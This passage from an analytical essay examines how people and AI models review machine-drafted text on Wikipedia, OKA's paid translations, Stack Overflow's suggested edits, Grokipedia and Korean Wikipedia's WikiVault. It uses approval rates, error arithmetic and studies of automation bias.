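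The available evidence is indirect. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) reports a test in which six LLMs independently judged whether web pages were relevant to the claims that cited them and whether they supported those claims. The models disagreed on 115 decisions about support and 263 about relevance, so their mistakes were not identical. They disagreed about relevance mostly when a page was on the right subject but contradicted the claim. For example, a claim that a Taylor series is a finite sum might cite a textbook that defines it as an infinite one. These disagreements arose partly because the instructions did not clearly separate relevance from support, which better wording might fix. But when all six models agreed, their agreement can't show whether they were right or had all made the same mistake.

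A checker's mistakes are likely to be more independent of the drafter's if it compares the claim with a document instead of relying on its training. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes a program that finds fabricated citations this way. It looks up the publication record and has an LLM score, from 0 to 10, how well the citation matches it, so the LLM doesn't have to remember whether the paper exists. The choice of documents also seems to matter. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2026), DeVerna, Yang and colleagues tested 15 recent models on more than 6,000 claims that journalists had already checked. They concluded that the models need carefully selected material to be reliable, even when they can reason and search the web.

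The correlation between two checkers' misses would be easy to measure. Someone could run both on 200 citations that people have found to be bad and count the ones that both miss. If each misses 60, independent checkers would both miss about 18. If both missed 50, the second checker would be nearly useless, because it would catch only 10 of the 60 that the first missed. The Wikimedia researchers planned to run several models on the same hand-checked citations, which would provide the data for such a count. Until someone publishes one for Wikipedia, a reviewer can reasonably leave citations that a second model approves until last, but not skip them.

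### Jimmy Wales's proposal for rejected drafts

The best-known argument over AI in Wikipedia's review process was about advice to authors. 404 Media's *Jimmy Wales Says Wikipedia Could Use AI* reports that in July 2025 Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales suggested on his Wikipedia discussion page that an LLM could help with the draft queue.

Wales had been looking at a draft that reviewers had rejected several years earlier. Someone had tried to improve it and resubmitted it, but got the same standard message. Wales couldn't tell what the message referred to either, so he gave the page to ChatGPT and thought its advice was "pretty good". He accepted that a personal reply from an experienced editor would be better, but volunteers with a long queue don't have time to write one for every draft. He argued that an AI-written note could be more helpful than a template. The forum user brucethemoose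 quotes his explanation and the editors' replies from 404 Media's report.

Editors who read ChatGPT's advice found it full of mistakes. It recommended using press releases from Harvard Business School, although Wikipedia doesn't count press releases as independent sources or as evidence that a subject deserves an article. It also confused the rules on which subjects qualify for an article, verifiability, and how much space to give different views. One editor said that if such advice were wrong "even 5% of the time", newcomers would learn a distorted version of the rules and repeat it to others. The editors had rejected the idea by late August, according to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025).

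Wales was right about the problem, since a template that confuses Wikipedia's own co-founder is unlikely to help a first-time author. But the editors had the better argument about this solution, because the advice would go to newcomers, who are least able to notice that it was wrong. Even Wales, with far more experience, had thought it was good.

One Slashdot reader suggested giving ChatGPT the text of the policies, which would probably prevent some of the confusion. It might not be enough, since including the neutrality policy made no significant difference when Ashkinaze and colleagues tested older models. A reviewer could also correct the model's note before sending it. That would address the editors' main objection, but the reviewer would have to check both the draft and the note, and might find it quicker to write two sentences about what was wrong.

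In AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*, Wales said that Wikipedia would not let AI edit articles directly, and described fabrication by AI models as still "very, very bad". But he thought AI could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

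## When the person who prompts the model is the reviewer

Often the only person who reads machine-drafted text carefully, if anyone does, is the editor who prompted the model. English Wikipedia's rules largely rely on this self-review. The March 2026 guideline requires human review of a model's copyedits, and the editor who asked for them normally does it. Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guideline requires review by someone skilled in both languages, who can be the translator.

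People who review their own AI drafts know what they asked the model to do and which sources they gave it, and they can fix a mistake before any reader sees it. But they also want to publish, and people tend to trust automated suggestions too readily. Other editors can't tell from the page history whether they verified each claim or pasted the text in unread.

### How editors check a model's output

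Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used LLMs, mostly ChatGPT, for their edits. They found participants through a public invitation, referrals, and messages to editors who seemed to be using LLMs. Eleven spoke with them for about an hour each and five answered by email. The researchers grouped the answers into themes. Most participants were experienced, though their edit counts ranged from about 10 to more than 159,000.

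The experienced editors said they judged whether the output made sense, checked its facts and sources, and rewrote it to suit Wikipedia. One checked every word, asked friends about doubtful points, looked up terms on the web and then edited the text heavily. Another regenerated answers and compared several chatbots, which is a weaker check because models can make the same mistake.

A newcomer with a few hundred edits had a harder time. They wanted good content from the model but couldn't tell which parts to remove, even after reading the text several times, and saw the problem only when another editor pointed it out. More rereading would probably not have helped, because the newcomer didn't know Wikipedia's standards. An editor with 20 years' experience told the researchers that long practice made it easy to accept or reject a suggestion quickly, whereas a new user would "just accept, accept,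 accept".

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to a change in how people learn to edit. Newcomers typically began with small jobs such as fixing grammar, and learned the rules from other editors' corrections before trying anything harder. With an LLM, they can draft a whole article on their first day. They must then judge whether its sources are reliable, its tone is neutral and its subject deserves an article, without having learned how from smaller jobs.

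Some newcomers also ask the chatbot what the rules are. It correctly told one of them that an article needs citations and a notable subject, but ChatGPT's advice on Jimmy Wales's test draft was muddled.

Other editors reacted very differently to inexperienced and experienced participants. One inexperienced participant posted a draft and was immediately told that it looked LLM-written and was unwelcome. An experienced one was praised for a copyedit that ChatGPT had done. The editor with 20 years' experience was corrected less often by others and took this as a sign of better work. The work may have improved, but people may also check a trusted editor less. The same editor used LLMs to simplify medical and legal material, and long experience of Wikipedia's rules doesn't help anyone notice that a simplified account of a drug trial is wrong.

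The study relied on what editors reported and did not examine their edits, so it can't show how many errors got past either group. Its evidence about newcomers comes from a few people, and some of it is experienced editors' opinions of newcomers.

### OKA's paid translators

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss nonprofit, has relied on a much larger scale on drafters to check their own work. It pays people to translate Wikipedia articles and says on its website that it uses LLMs "to automate most of the work". In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), an April post on Diff, the Wikimedia movement's blog, OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports that 80 translators published 10,000 articles in three years. Roughly half were on the Spanish and Portuguese Wikipedias.

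Zimmermann gave a higher total of over 13,000 articles, 4,800 of them in English, in a discussion on English Wikipedia's administrators' noticeboard that began in January 2026. The search company Kagi (2026) has reproduced the discussion.

At OKA, a translator chooses an article, decides whether it is suitable and has an LLM draft the translation. The translator must then review every sentence, verify the facts and citations, and adapt the wording before publishing under their own account. OKA first used ordinary machine translation, but Zimmermann found that LLMs wrote clearer drafts, which left translators more time for checking.

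According to OKA's instructions, its translators usually have no experience of editing Wikipedia when they start. OKA recruits them through LinkedIn and personal referrals because it wants to bring new people to the encyclopedia. Senior translators review their work in detail during a trial period and less closely afterwards.

OKA pays by the hour, with no quotas or bonuses for volume, so translators don't earn more by skipping checks. But 404 Media found a job advertisement that offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on their size. That would leave two to eight hours per article. Zimmermann replied that there was no fixed quota and that some of the problem cases had involved unusually high output for the time spent. Even with hourly pay, a new translator who has read the advertisement may feel pressure to rush.

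The detailed instructions also require less checking than Zimmermann describes. In the April 2026 version, translators should make sure that each reference is correct, but they need only "briefly check" that it supports its statement, and only if it isn't behind a paywall.

New English articles from OKA get a second reader because its paid translators have to submit them to Articles for Creation. One reviewer wrote on the noticeboard that the few OKA drafts they had accepted seemed fine. But the reviewer had not looked specifically for translation problems, and thought investigating them was beyond the scope of the draft queue. When translators expand an existing article, they publish directly.

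### What the translators corrected

In late 2025, OKA compared LLM drafts with the published versions of 119 articles, with support from Wikimedia CH, the Swiss Wikimedia organisation. The articles covered 10 language pairs and the study analysed 1,068 hours of translation work, or about nine hours per article. *Ten thousand translated articles* gives these results:

- Translators changed 27% of the machine text before publishing it.
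- Of their corrections, 74% fixed problems that the model had introduced, and 26% fixed weaknesses in the original article.
- Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the original meaning.

Zimmermann concluded that nobody can publish this output without review. The study also led OKA to recommend Claude and ChatGPT instead of Grok, which had done best in its earlier, less detailed tests.

The results are good evidence that these translators did real work, since someone who pastes in a draft unread changes nothing. But comparing the drafts with the published articles reveals only the errors they caught, because a missed error stays the same in both, just as a correct sentence does. Nine hours is more than the advertised pace allows, so the articles may have been longer or received more care than usual.

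The 5–6% figure is a share of errors, so its importance depends on how many errors there were. Suppose each draft contained 50, of which 5.5% changed the meaning, and translators caught nine out of ten of those. Across 10,000 articles, the number left would be:

10,000 × 50 × 0.055 × 0.1 = 2,750

The figures of 50 and nine out of ten are invented. Someone other than the translator who is fluent in both languages would have to reread the published articles to get real ones.

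### What other editors found

One OKA draft described the origins of the La Bourdonnaye family, citing page 147 of a book. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits Wikipedia as Chaotic Enby, found that page 147 covered families from Cadelac to Cado. The book mentioned the La Bourdonnayes on page 114, but not the lordship in Brittany that the draft said they came from, so correcting the page number would not have made the citation support the claim.

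Lebleu then spot-checked the first few OKA translations on a list and told 404 Media that some had swapped sources or unsourced additions. In an article on the 1879 French Senate election, the translator had added paragraphs with sources on unrelated matters. Another editor found a translation with a whole passage under "River transport", a section that anyone comparing the two pages would have seen was empty in the French article.

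OKA's founder, Zimmermann, also missed a problem. According to the noticeboard discussion that Kagi reproduces, Zimmermann removed a warning tag from a passage with fabricated sources and explained this as a misunderstanding about whether the passage was a translation or an addition. An editor later deleted the passage, but a fabricated source elsewhere in the article remained until someone else checked.

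Lebleu did the spot check to avoid relying on cherry-picked cases, but a few articles from the top of a list can't give an error rate. LLMs also didn't cause all of the problems. Editors had complained about OKA's machine translations since 2022, citing poor English and duplicate articles.

### Why few flags don't mean few errors

Zimmermann's main defence in *Ten thousand translated articles* is that people have flagged "well under 1%" of the 10,000 articles for such problems, which mostly affected a small part of each article. Zimmermann argues that systematic problems would have led to mass deletions or waves of suspensions.

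This argument confuses the flag rate with the error rate. Leaving aside mistaken flags:

flag rate = share of articles with errors × share of those articles that someone flags

The same flag rate of 1% could therefore reflect very different levels of error:

| Share of faulty articles that someone flags | Share of all articles that are faulty |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 20% |
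| 1% | 100% |

If the flags are correct, the share of faulty articles is at least the flag rate. It could be higher by an unknown amount, because a faulty article that nobody has checked counts as a success.

People probably flag only a small share of the faulty articles. Checking a translation properly requires someone who can read both languages and access the sources. One editor on the noticeboard reported spending an hour trying to verify four sources. At that speed, checking 20 citations in each of OKA's 4,800 English articles would take 24,000 hours. Another editor pointed out that nobody had checked the translations systematically, and that most of what WikiProject AI Cleanup finds has gone unnoticed for months or years.

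Piotr Konieczny, an editor who defended OKA, replied that unreported problems might not exist. That is fair, since a lack of checking isn't evidence of errors and OKA's true error rate could be low. But Zimmermann accepted in the same discussion that people would find more examples if they really looked.

A random sample would settle much of this. If 1% of the articles were faulty, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one faulty article about 95% of the time:

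1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If careful reviewers found no faulty articles among 300, that would be good evidence that the fault rate is below 1%. Checking 20 citations per article at 15 minutes each would take 1,500 hours. This is a lot of work, but only about 40% more than the 1,068 hours that OKA's own study covered.

### Citations inherited from the foreign article

Translation appeals to editors partly because, as Zimmermann puts it, "the sourcing is already done", though someone may have done it badly. Suppose French Wikipedia has an article on the small-town bridge that cites the local history for the claim that the county widened the bridge "after a flood". A translator who puts the sentence into perfect English and compares it word by word with the French will find nothing wrong, and the unsupported claim will then appear in two languages. A reader who looks at both articles may take their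 agreement as confirmation.

Flawless translations could often repeat unsupported claims from the original articles. If a foreign-language biography were as poorly sourced as the average English one that Walden and colleagues studied, its translation would contain about 17 such claims. OKA tries to translate articles that have received a quality grade in their own language, and these may be better sourced.

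Wikipedia's LLM-assisted translation guideline requires translators to check the sources in the original article and make sure that the English text reflects them fairly, so comparing the two articles is not enough. This checking takes time. Konieczny objected to a similar requirement for OKA, arguing that it would make translating an article more work than writing one from scratch.

Translators who try to improve an article's sourcing can introduce errors. Sourcing standards differ between languages, and OKA's instructions describe finding additional sources as a large part of the work. A new translator may not know what makes a source acceptable, and a model will readily suggest a source. In the case Zimmermann considered most serious, a translator had added content that was not in the original, including a citation to an unrelated page. Zimmermann concluded that the main risk comes from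 translators acting as editors, rather than from translation itself.

### OKA's second-model check and Wikipedia's new rule

After the noticeboard discussion, OKA tightened its guidance. Zimmermann writes in *Ten thousand translated articles* that translators may now keep a sentence only if they have checked by hand that its inline sources clearly support it, and must not add material of their own. This would address both inherited citations and invented additions, if translators follow it. By April, OKA had not fully updated its detailed instructions, which still let translators translate unsourced passages and find sources for them.

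OKA also introduced a check in which the translator gives a different LLM the original article and the finished translation, and asks it to point out discrepancies, omissions and inaccuracies. Zimmermann told 404 Media that OKA was rolling this out as a requirement and that it seemed highly effective at first, though according to the later Diff post, OKA was still testing prompts. Zimmermann accepts that using AI to check AI can fail, and presents the check as an addition to human review.

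This check should work well for some errors, because the second model is given both texts and doesn't need to find or download anything. It would probably have caught the passage added to the empty section on river transport. But it compares the translation with the foreign article, not with the books and web pages cited there, so it would not flag the bridge sentence. The check also depends on the translator reading the second model's report, and some translators had apparently not read the first model's draft.

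Several editors wanted someone else to check the translations. One suggested that OKA pay a couple of people more to review translations before publication, or have translators check one another's work. Zimmermann offered to try peer review in January and was still studying it in April.

English Wikipedia's editors left self-review in place but added a penalty for failure. Their rule requires OKA translators to verify everything they add against the cited source. If a translator has correctly received four warnings for failed verification within six months, administrators will block them on the next failure without further warning. Editors may then delete the blocked translator's text unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. The rule covers only content that translators add after its adoption.

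One editor worried that the first requirement would prevent translators from using text with offline sources. The editor who proposed the rule replied, in the discussion Kagi reproduces, that nobody could assume those citations were accurate any more because of concerns about invented content, and that translators could get many of the sources through libraries. Zimmermann welcomed the rule but would have preferred the same standard for everyone. OKA's own disciplinary rules, as written, are stricter, because a second formal warning from the organisation typically ends a translator's grant.

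Like the flag rate, the new rule depends on someone noticing the errors. A translator who publishes five articles a week will produce 130 in six months. Suppose half of them contain an unsupported claim, and other editors notice one in twenty of those. The translator would receive about three warnings and never reach the limit. But an editor who finds one bad translation may well check the same person's other work, which would make a block more likely.

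## What approval rates show about review

Other editors can't see how carefully a translator checked a draft. Tools that propose one small edit at a time leave a better record, because they log whether a person accepted or rejected each suggestion. The tool's operators can use this log to calculate its approval rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers accept. A high rate may mean that the suggestions are good, or that reviewers accept them without checking them.

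### Suggested links and short descriptions

Wikimedia's Add a Link tool suggests linking a phrase in an article to another article, and a newcomer only has to decide whether the link is right. By August 2021, the Wikimedia Growth team, which builds features for new editors, was offering it to half of new accounts on ten Wikipedias, including the Arabic, French and Polish ones. The team's *2021 Add a Link Experiment Analysis* (2021) reports that, in a controlled experiment that year, the tool led newcomers to make more edits that nobody reverted. English Wikipedia moved from a 20% rollout to a full one on 3 September 2025, according to Wikimedia.

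The early revert rates were low, but like the low flag rate for OKA's translations, they may only mean that few people checked. According to Wikipedia's Growth Team features page, as of December 2021 editors had reverted about 13% of the 10,739 edits that newcomers made through English Wikipedia's newcomer tasks, compared with about 28% of newcomers' edits generally. The 13% figure covers copyedits and some new text with references as well as suggested links. Patrollers also have less to object to in small, easy edits.

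A short description is the phrase that appears with a Wikipedia article's title in search results, such as "Territory of Canada" for Yukon. *Integrating Machine-Generated Short Descriptions into the Wikipedia Android App* (Šakota, Brant and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, apparently from 2023, of descriptions written by Descartes, a language model that is now old. Editors writing a description in the app could tap to see two suggestions, then use one, change it or write their own. Over about six weeks, 256 editors published 2,125 of the model's descriptions.

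In the detailed logs, which cover only editors who agreed to them, editors accepted 23.5% of suggestions unchanged and 14.5% after changing them. The other 62% count as rejected, including cases where the editor never tapped to see the suggestions. The approval rate among suggestions that editors saw was therefore higher than 38%, by an unknown amount.

Volunteers then graded descriptions in 12 languages from 1 to 5. Accepted machine descriptions averaged 4.1 and human ones 4.2. The graders also said which descriptions they would revert as beyond repair and which they would rewrite:

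| How the editor wrote the description | Graders would revert | Graders would rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a suggestion | 2.3% | 25.0% |
| Had suggestions available but wrote their own | 5.7% | 38.4% |
| Had no suggestions available | 15.0% | 25.8% |

The first row may look good partly because editors accepted suggestions for easy articles and wrote their own descriptions for hard ones. That can't explain the whole difference in reverts, because graders would revert far fewer descriptions in the second row than in the third. But they would rewrite more of those in the second row, so the suggestions may have prevented hopeless descriptions without reducing the number of mediocre ones. The error rate for accepted suggestions is 2.3% if only hopeless descriptions count as errors, and about 27% if those that need rewriting count too. Editors reverted only 20 machine descriptions during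 the trial, or about 1% of those published, which is less than half the share that graders thought should be reverted.

There is some evidence that editors chose carefully. The app showed the two suggestions in random order, yet editors picked the one the model had ranked first 65% of the time, and graders scored these top-ranked suggestions slightly higher. Suggestions accepted by editors with more than 50 edits received an average grade of 4.4, compared with 3.6 for those accepted by less experienced editors. Šakota and colleagues conclude that experienced editors are better at choosing. This is probably true, but the two groups worked on somewhat different articles, because only editors with at least 50 edits saw suggestions for biographies of living people.

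That restriction was one of the trial's safeguards. Participants also needed at least three previous edits, and the team monitored accepted suggestions in case it had to stop the trial early. Afterwards, the researchers recommended excluding articles about living people altogether, hiding any description with a date that the article doesn't support, and, in six languages including English, limiting the feature to editors with 50 or more edits. Wikimedia's design guidance separately calls for warning editors that machine suggestions can be wrong or incomplete.

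None of these measures would slow an experienced editor who accepted every suggestion. The researchers also recommended showing only the model's first choice, since it was usually better. This should improve the average suggestion, but it would remove the only evidence in the logs that editors compared suggestions before accepting them.

### How approval can rise while review gets worse

Suppose a share *a* of a tool's suggestions is good. Reviewers accept good suggestions with probability *h* and bad ones with probability *m*. Then:

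approval rate = ah + (1 − a)m

residual error rate = (1 − a)m / (ah + (1 − a)m)

The residual error rate is the share of accepted suggestions that are wrong. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 900 good and 100 bad, and reviewers accept 882 of the good ones. If they also accept 20 of the bad ones, the approval rate is 90% and the residual error rate is 2.2%. If they become careless and accept 80 of the bad ones, the approval rate rises to 96% and the residual error rate to 8.3%. Someone who saw only the approval rate would probably conclude that the tool had improved.

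A steady approval rate isn't reassuring either, because the tool and its reviewers can get worse together. If 95% of suggestions are good, and reviewers accept 98% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, approval is 94.1% and 1.1% of accepted suggestions are wrong. If only 85% are good, and reviewers still accept 98% of the good ones but now accept 72% of the bad ones, approval is still 94.1%, but 11.5% of accepted suggestions are wrong. This could easily happen if a tool expands from simple articles to difficult ones while its regular users come to trust it.

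The approval rate is even less informative about reviewers when the tool is very good. If 99% of suggestions are good, reviewers who catch every bad suggestion have an approval rate only one percentage point lower than reviewers who catch none.

### Measuring how many bad suggestions reviewers accept

The most direct way to estimate *m* is to plant incorrect suggestions in the queue and measure the share that reviewers accept. If they accept 30 of 100, *m* is about 30%, with a margin of error of roughly nine percentage points. Airport security uses the same method when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

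The planted errors have to resemble real ones. Reviewers will catch a description of Yukon as a vegetable, but that is weak evidence that they would notice a wrong date. For cited text, a realistic planted error would be a plausible detail added to a supported sentence but missing from the source, such as "after a flood" in the sentence about the small-town bridge.

Planting errors is also awkward on Wikipedia because an accepted edit usually goes live at once, so the tool would have to stop planted suggestions from reaching the article. Volunteers should know that tests are taking place, since many would resent finding out later. Telling them will probably make them more careful, so the test may underestimate how often they normally accept bad suggestions.

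The alternative is for a second person to re-check a random sample without knowing the first reviewer's decision. Suppose reviewers accepted 900 of 1,000 suggestions. A second reviewer checks 200 of the accepted ones and finds 10 bad, which implies about 45 bad ones among all 900. The second reviewer then checks the 100 rejected suggestions and finds that 80 really were bad. The first reviewers therefore accepted about 45 of 125 bad suggestions:

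m ≈ 45 / (45 + 80) = 36%

Estimating the residual error rate takes only a sample of accepted suggestions, but estimating *m* takes samples of both accepted and rejected ones. Šakota and colleagues had graders score only the accepted machine descriptions, so their trial gives an estimate of how many bad descriptions got through, but not of what share of the bad ones editors caught. OKA's comparison of drafts with published translations counted corrections but not missed errors.

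Having a second reviewer re-check approved edits won't reveal mistakes that both reviewers make. If neither opens the cited source, neither will notice that it doesn't support the claim. Checking cited claims is slow because the reviewer has to read the source, but a few hundred careful checks would show more about the quality of the edits than the approval rate from a million quick ones.

### Over-trust, rare errors and tired reviewers

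Older laboratory experiments suggest reviewers will often accept bad suggestions. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid wrongly told them to act, most did, even though the gauges contradicted it.

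People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, reports that people searching cluttered images missed 7% of the target objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Attention also falls over time. In *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more after the first half hour.

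None of these experiments used text, and the researchers assigned the tasks. Wikipedia's volunteers choose their tasks and can stop when they get bored, so the decline that Mackworth found probably matters less for them. It may matter more for a patroller determined to clear a backlog, or a paid translator who has to work set hours.

The effect of rarity is harder to avoid because reviewers decide whether to open a source partly from experience. After 50 good suggestions in a row, it is reasonable to save time by accepting the next one unread, but reviewers can miss a rare bad suggestion this way. The 30% figure shouldn't be applied to citation checks, since comparing a sentence with a source is very different from scanning an image.

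A better tool can leave fewer errors even if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose the share of good suggestions rises from 90% to 99%, and reviewers respond by accepting 50% of the bad ones instead of 20%. If they still accept 98% of the good ones, the share of accepted suggestions that are bad falls from 2.2% to about 0.5%. If reviewers had stayed as careful as before, it would have fallen to 0.2%.

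It is less clear how over-trust differs among volunteers. Unlike Skitka's students, who were new to the task, people who edit articles on subjects they know can often spot a mistake without opening a source. But volunteers who distrust a suggestion tool will probably stop using it, leaving the decisions to those who trust it most.

### Nearly four million suggested edits on Stack Overflow

The largest set of accept-or-reject decisions comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. People with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can't directly edit other people's posts, but they can suggest edits. Two votes to approve an edit normally apply it, and two votes to reject it discard it. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,888,805 suggested edits from 2011 to May 2023, excluding those that failed only because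 someone else had edited the post at the same time. Reviewers approved 84.3% of the edits analysed.

People wrote nearly all of these suggestions before LLMs were in wide use, so the study is evidence about human review rather than machine drafting. Its approval rate is also consistent with very different levels of error. If reviewers accepted 95% of good edits, the possibilities include these:

| Bad edits that reviewers accept | Share of suggestions that are good | Accepted edits that are bad |
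|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87% | 1.5% |
| 30% | 84% | 5.8% |
| 50% | 76% | 14% |
| 70% | 57% | 35% |

Someone would have to re-check a sample of accepted edits to choose between these rows. Shanto and colleagues read 690 rejected edits, but no comparable sample of accepted ones. About 53% of the rejected edits made trivial changes, such as new indentation, and 20% used the edit form to ask a question or add a comment. About 26% were harmful, for example because they broke working code, removed essential context or added spam. The harmful edits that reviewers caught were therefore about 4% of all suggestions, and the number they missed is unknown.

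Requiring two votes helps only if each reviewer is more likely to reject a bad edit than to accept it. If each reviewer independently accepts a bad edit with probability *m*, the chance that two approvals come before two rejections is m²(3 − 2m). The requirement therefore reduces a 20% chance of accepting a bad edit to about 10%, but raises an 80% chance to about 90%.

Approval also varied with the contributor's reputation. Reviewers approved 66% of edits from people with up to 200 reputation points and 94% from those with 1,201 to 1,400. The second group may have written better edits, or reviewers may have been more lenient with them, and approval rates can't separate the two explanations. Shanto and colleagues raise the possibility of bias and suggest studying what happens around the site's reputation thresholds.

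The researchers also trained a model to predict which edits reviewers would reject, using 35 features such as the size of the change and the contributor's history. Of these, the contributor's earlier approval rate differed most between accepted and rejected edits. At one setting, the model flagged 52% of edits for early review, including 81% of the rejected edits. At a stricter setting, it flagged 15% of edits, including 42% of the rejected ones. The model would be useful for ordering a review queue.

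The researchers suggest that a site could go further and automatically accept low-risk edits after a waiting period. If Stack Overflow had done this at the first setting, its approval rate would have risen from about 84% to 87%, assuming the model worked equally well on the full dataset. The entire increase would have come from accepting edits that reviewers would have rejected. Contributors whose mistakes had been approved before would also get less scrutiny the next time, because the model uses past approvals as a sign of quality.

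General-purpose LLMs did much worse as reviewers. Shanto and colleagues had three of them review 500 edits, half of which human reviewers had approved. GPT-4o accepted 76% of the approved edits but also 69% of the rejected ones, and Qwen2.5-32B accepted 91% and 76%. These are old models, and they did not see the contributors' histories. Human reviewers also rejected many of the edits for being trivial rather than inaccurate. Even so, a site that used GPT-4o this way would have had a respectable approval rate even though the reviews did almost nothing to filter edits.

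### Grokipedia, where a model decides

On Grokipedia, people can only suggest edits and a model decides whether to accept them, which reverses the usual arrangement. Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, launched the encyclopedia in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles written by its LLM, Grok. A reader highlights text and fills in a form describing the change, with sources if they wish. Grok then approves or rejects the suggestion and makes any approved change itself. *Anyone can try to edit Grokipedia 0.2 but Grok is running the show* reports that the site showed 22,319 approved edits a few weeks after it opened to suggestions. Calculating an approval rate would also require the number of rejected suggestions.

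Researchers later calculated approval rates from Grokipedia's public logs. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. By then, Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions. *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) reports that the site had approved or implemented 76.5% of factual edits before reviews stopped in late April. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes.

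Grok's approval rates are lower than Stack Overflow's, which could mean that Grok reviews more strictly or that it received worse suggestions. The Tow Center's data include spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically alongside real corrections. Nobody has published a re-check of a random sample of Grok's decisions, so neither *m* nor the residual error rate is known.

Grok's reviews of its own suggestions are the least reassuring, because a model may accept an error for the same reason it proposed it. Grok does reject many of its suggestions. In one case CJR describes, it proposed adding to a politician's entry that she had refused a television interview, then rejected the edit as a minor personal conflict. It rejected that edit as unimportant, but it also proposes false statements. The day after the release of a batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein, it suggested adding to Musk's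 entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although that batch mentioned him several times. CJR does not report whether Grok accepted the suggestion.

Even the record of decisions has been unreliable. PolitiFact found in an early review that Grokipedia had no feature for viewing past edits. The site later had a public log for each article, but an apparent mass rewrite on 14 March 2026 removed passages that many suggestions referred to. Suggestions that Grok had approved then appeared in the log as rejected, with the message "Highlighted section not found". On the entry for the actress Prunella Scales, all ten edits from launch week appear as approved in the Tow Center's archive, but nine of them later appeared as rejected on the site. Their approval rate is therefore 100% in the archive and 10% in the later log, although the article seems to have kept the changes.

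The halt in April can also make an approval rate misleading. DiResta and Robertson counted 13,002 suggestions stuck "in review" in the pages they examined, including requests to add SpaceX's June stock market listing to the company's entry. A rate that leaves out these suggestions stays where it was in April, even though the researchers found no sign that any article had changed in more than three months.

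Grokipedia has since resumed accepting edits, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), a Chinese technology news report from 1 October. A redesigned page now shows more of the latest changes at once, which could make it easier for outsiders to sample Grok's approvals and check them against their sources.

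## Review under volume on Korean Wikipedia

Grokipedia's backlog grew because reviews stopped. A backlog also grows while reviewers keep working, if drafts arrive faster than people can check them:

backlog tomorrow = backlog today + new drafts − drafts reviewed

If 20 drafts arrive each day and reviewers check 15, the backlog grows by 5 a day, or about 1,800 in a year. A draft that joins the end of the queue after a year waits about four months. If a new tool doubles the drafts to 40 a day and reviewers still check 15, the backlog grows by 25 a day, five times as fast as before.

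The same thing can happen within one person's week. An editor with ten hours available, who needs four hours to translate an article by hand and one hour to check it, can finish two articles. If a tool cuts the translation to half an hour, the editor can finish six or seven and still check each one. An editor who skips the checking can publish 20, which other people then need 20 hours to check.

The fullest account of human review under high volume on Wikipedia covers the Korean edition and its translation tool, WikiVault. Song and colleagues interviewed ten of the tool's users and analysed the site's public records of edits and readership. One co-author, Ted Yoo, is named as the tool's developer on Wikipedia's WikiVault page. His role is a greater concern for the study's interpretations than for its counts, which others can reproduce from the same records.

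### How WikiVault works

One long-time editor told the researchers that Korean Wikipedia has about a tenth as many articles as the English edition but only about 2.5% as many active contributors. Good sources in Korean are also scarce on many subjects, so editors rely heavily on translation to add articles. Earlier tools often broke templates, the reusable code behind infoboxes and citations, and one editor preferred to translate from scratch.

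Yoo built WikiVault with money and testing from Wikimedia Korea, the local association of Wikipedia contributors. They released it in spring 2025 without holding a public debate first, because Korean Wikipedia doesn't require approval for optional tools of this kind. An interviewee had expected a long, unproductive argument about AI if editors heard about the tool before they could try it.

A user can translate all or part of an English article and give the model instructions. The software finds Korean equivalents for the links and templates, the model translates the text, and the software then tidies the code. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash in mid-2025, according to *WikiProject Korea/WikiVault*, grapesurgeon's English summary of the tool's documentation. The tool's developers wanted more consistent Korean than ordinary machine translation produces, since Korean has several levels of politeness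 and an encyclopedia should use only one.

To draft a new article, a user types a title and a short explanation, then approves or rejects each source that WikiVault finds. Downes (2025) quotes an announcement that the tool "drafts articles based on reliable sources". But one user who made a draft about *gochujang-jjigae*, a chilli-paste stew, found that its sources were blogs and columns that Wikipedia doesn't accept, so the search for sources had to start again. Another often discarded the drafts because their references were unreliable. Edit summaries began to distinguish drafting from translation in July 2025. From then on, drafting accounted for only 0.7% of the articles people created with WikiVault, so the study is almost entirely about translation.

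People who tested the tool worried most about who would be responsible for the results. WikiVault therefore displays a notice that "translation results must be reviewed by the user". Registered users also have to turn the tool on in their preferences. The developers added this hurdle because they feared people would otherwise create many articles quickly and leave the community to clean them up. The software also adds a WikiVault tag to each edit in the page history, which Wikimedia Korea had requested so that people could track the edits.

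Users could technically avoid the tag, and it shows only that someone used WikiVault, not that anyone reviewed the result. At first, there was no daily limit on how much one person could publish. The tool handled one request at a time to control costs, but grapesurgeon reports that its quick mode took only about three seconds.

### Twenty-five new pages a day

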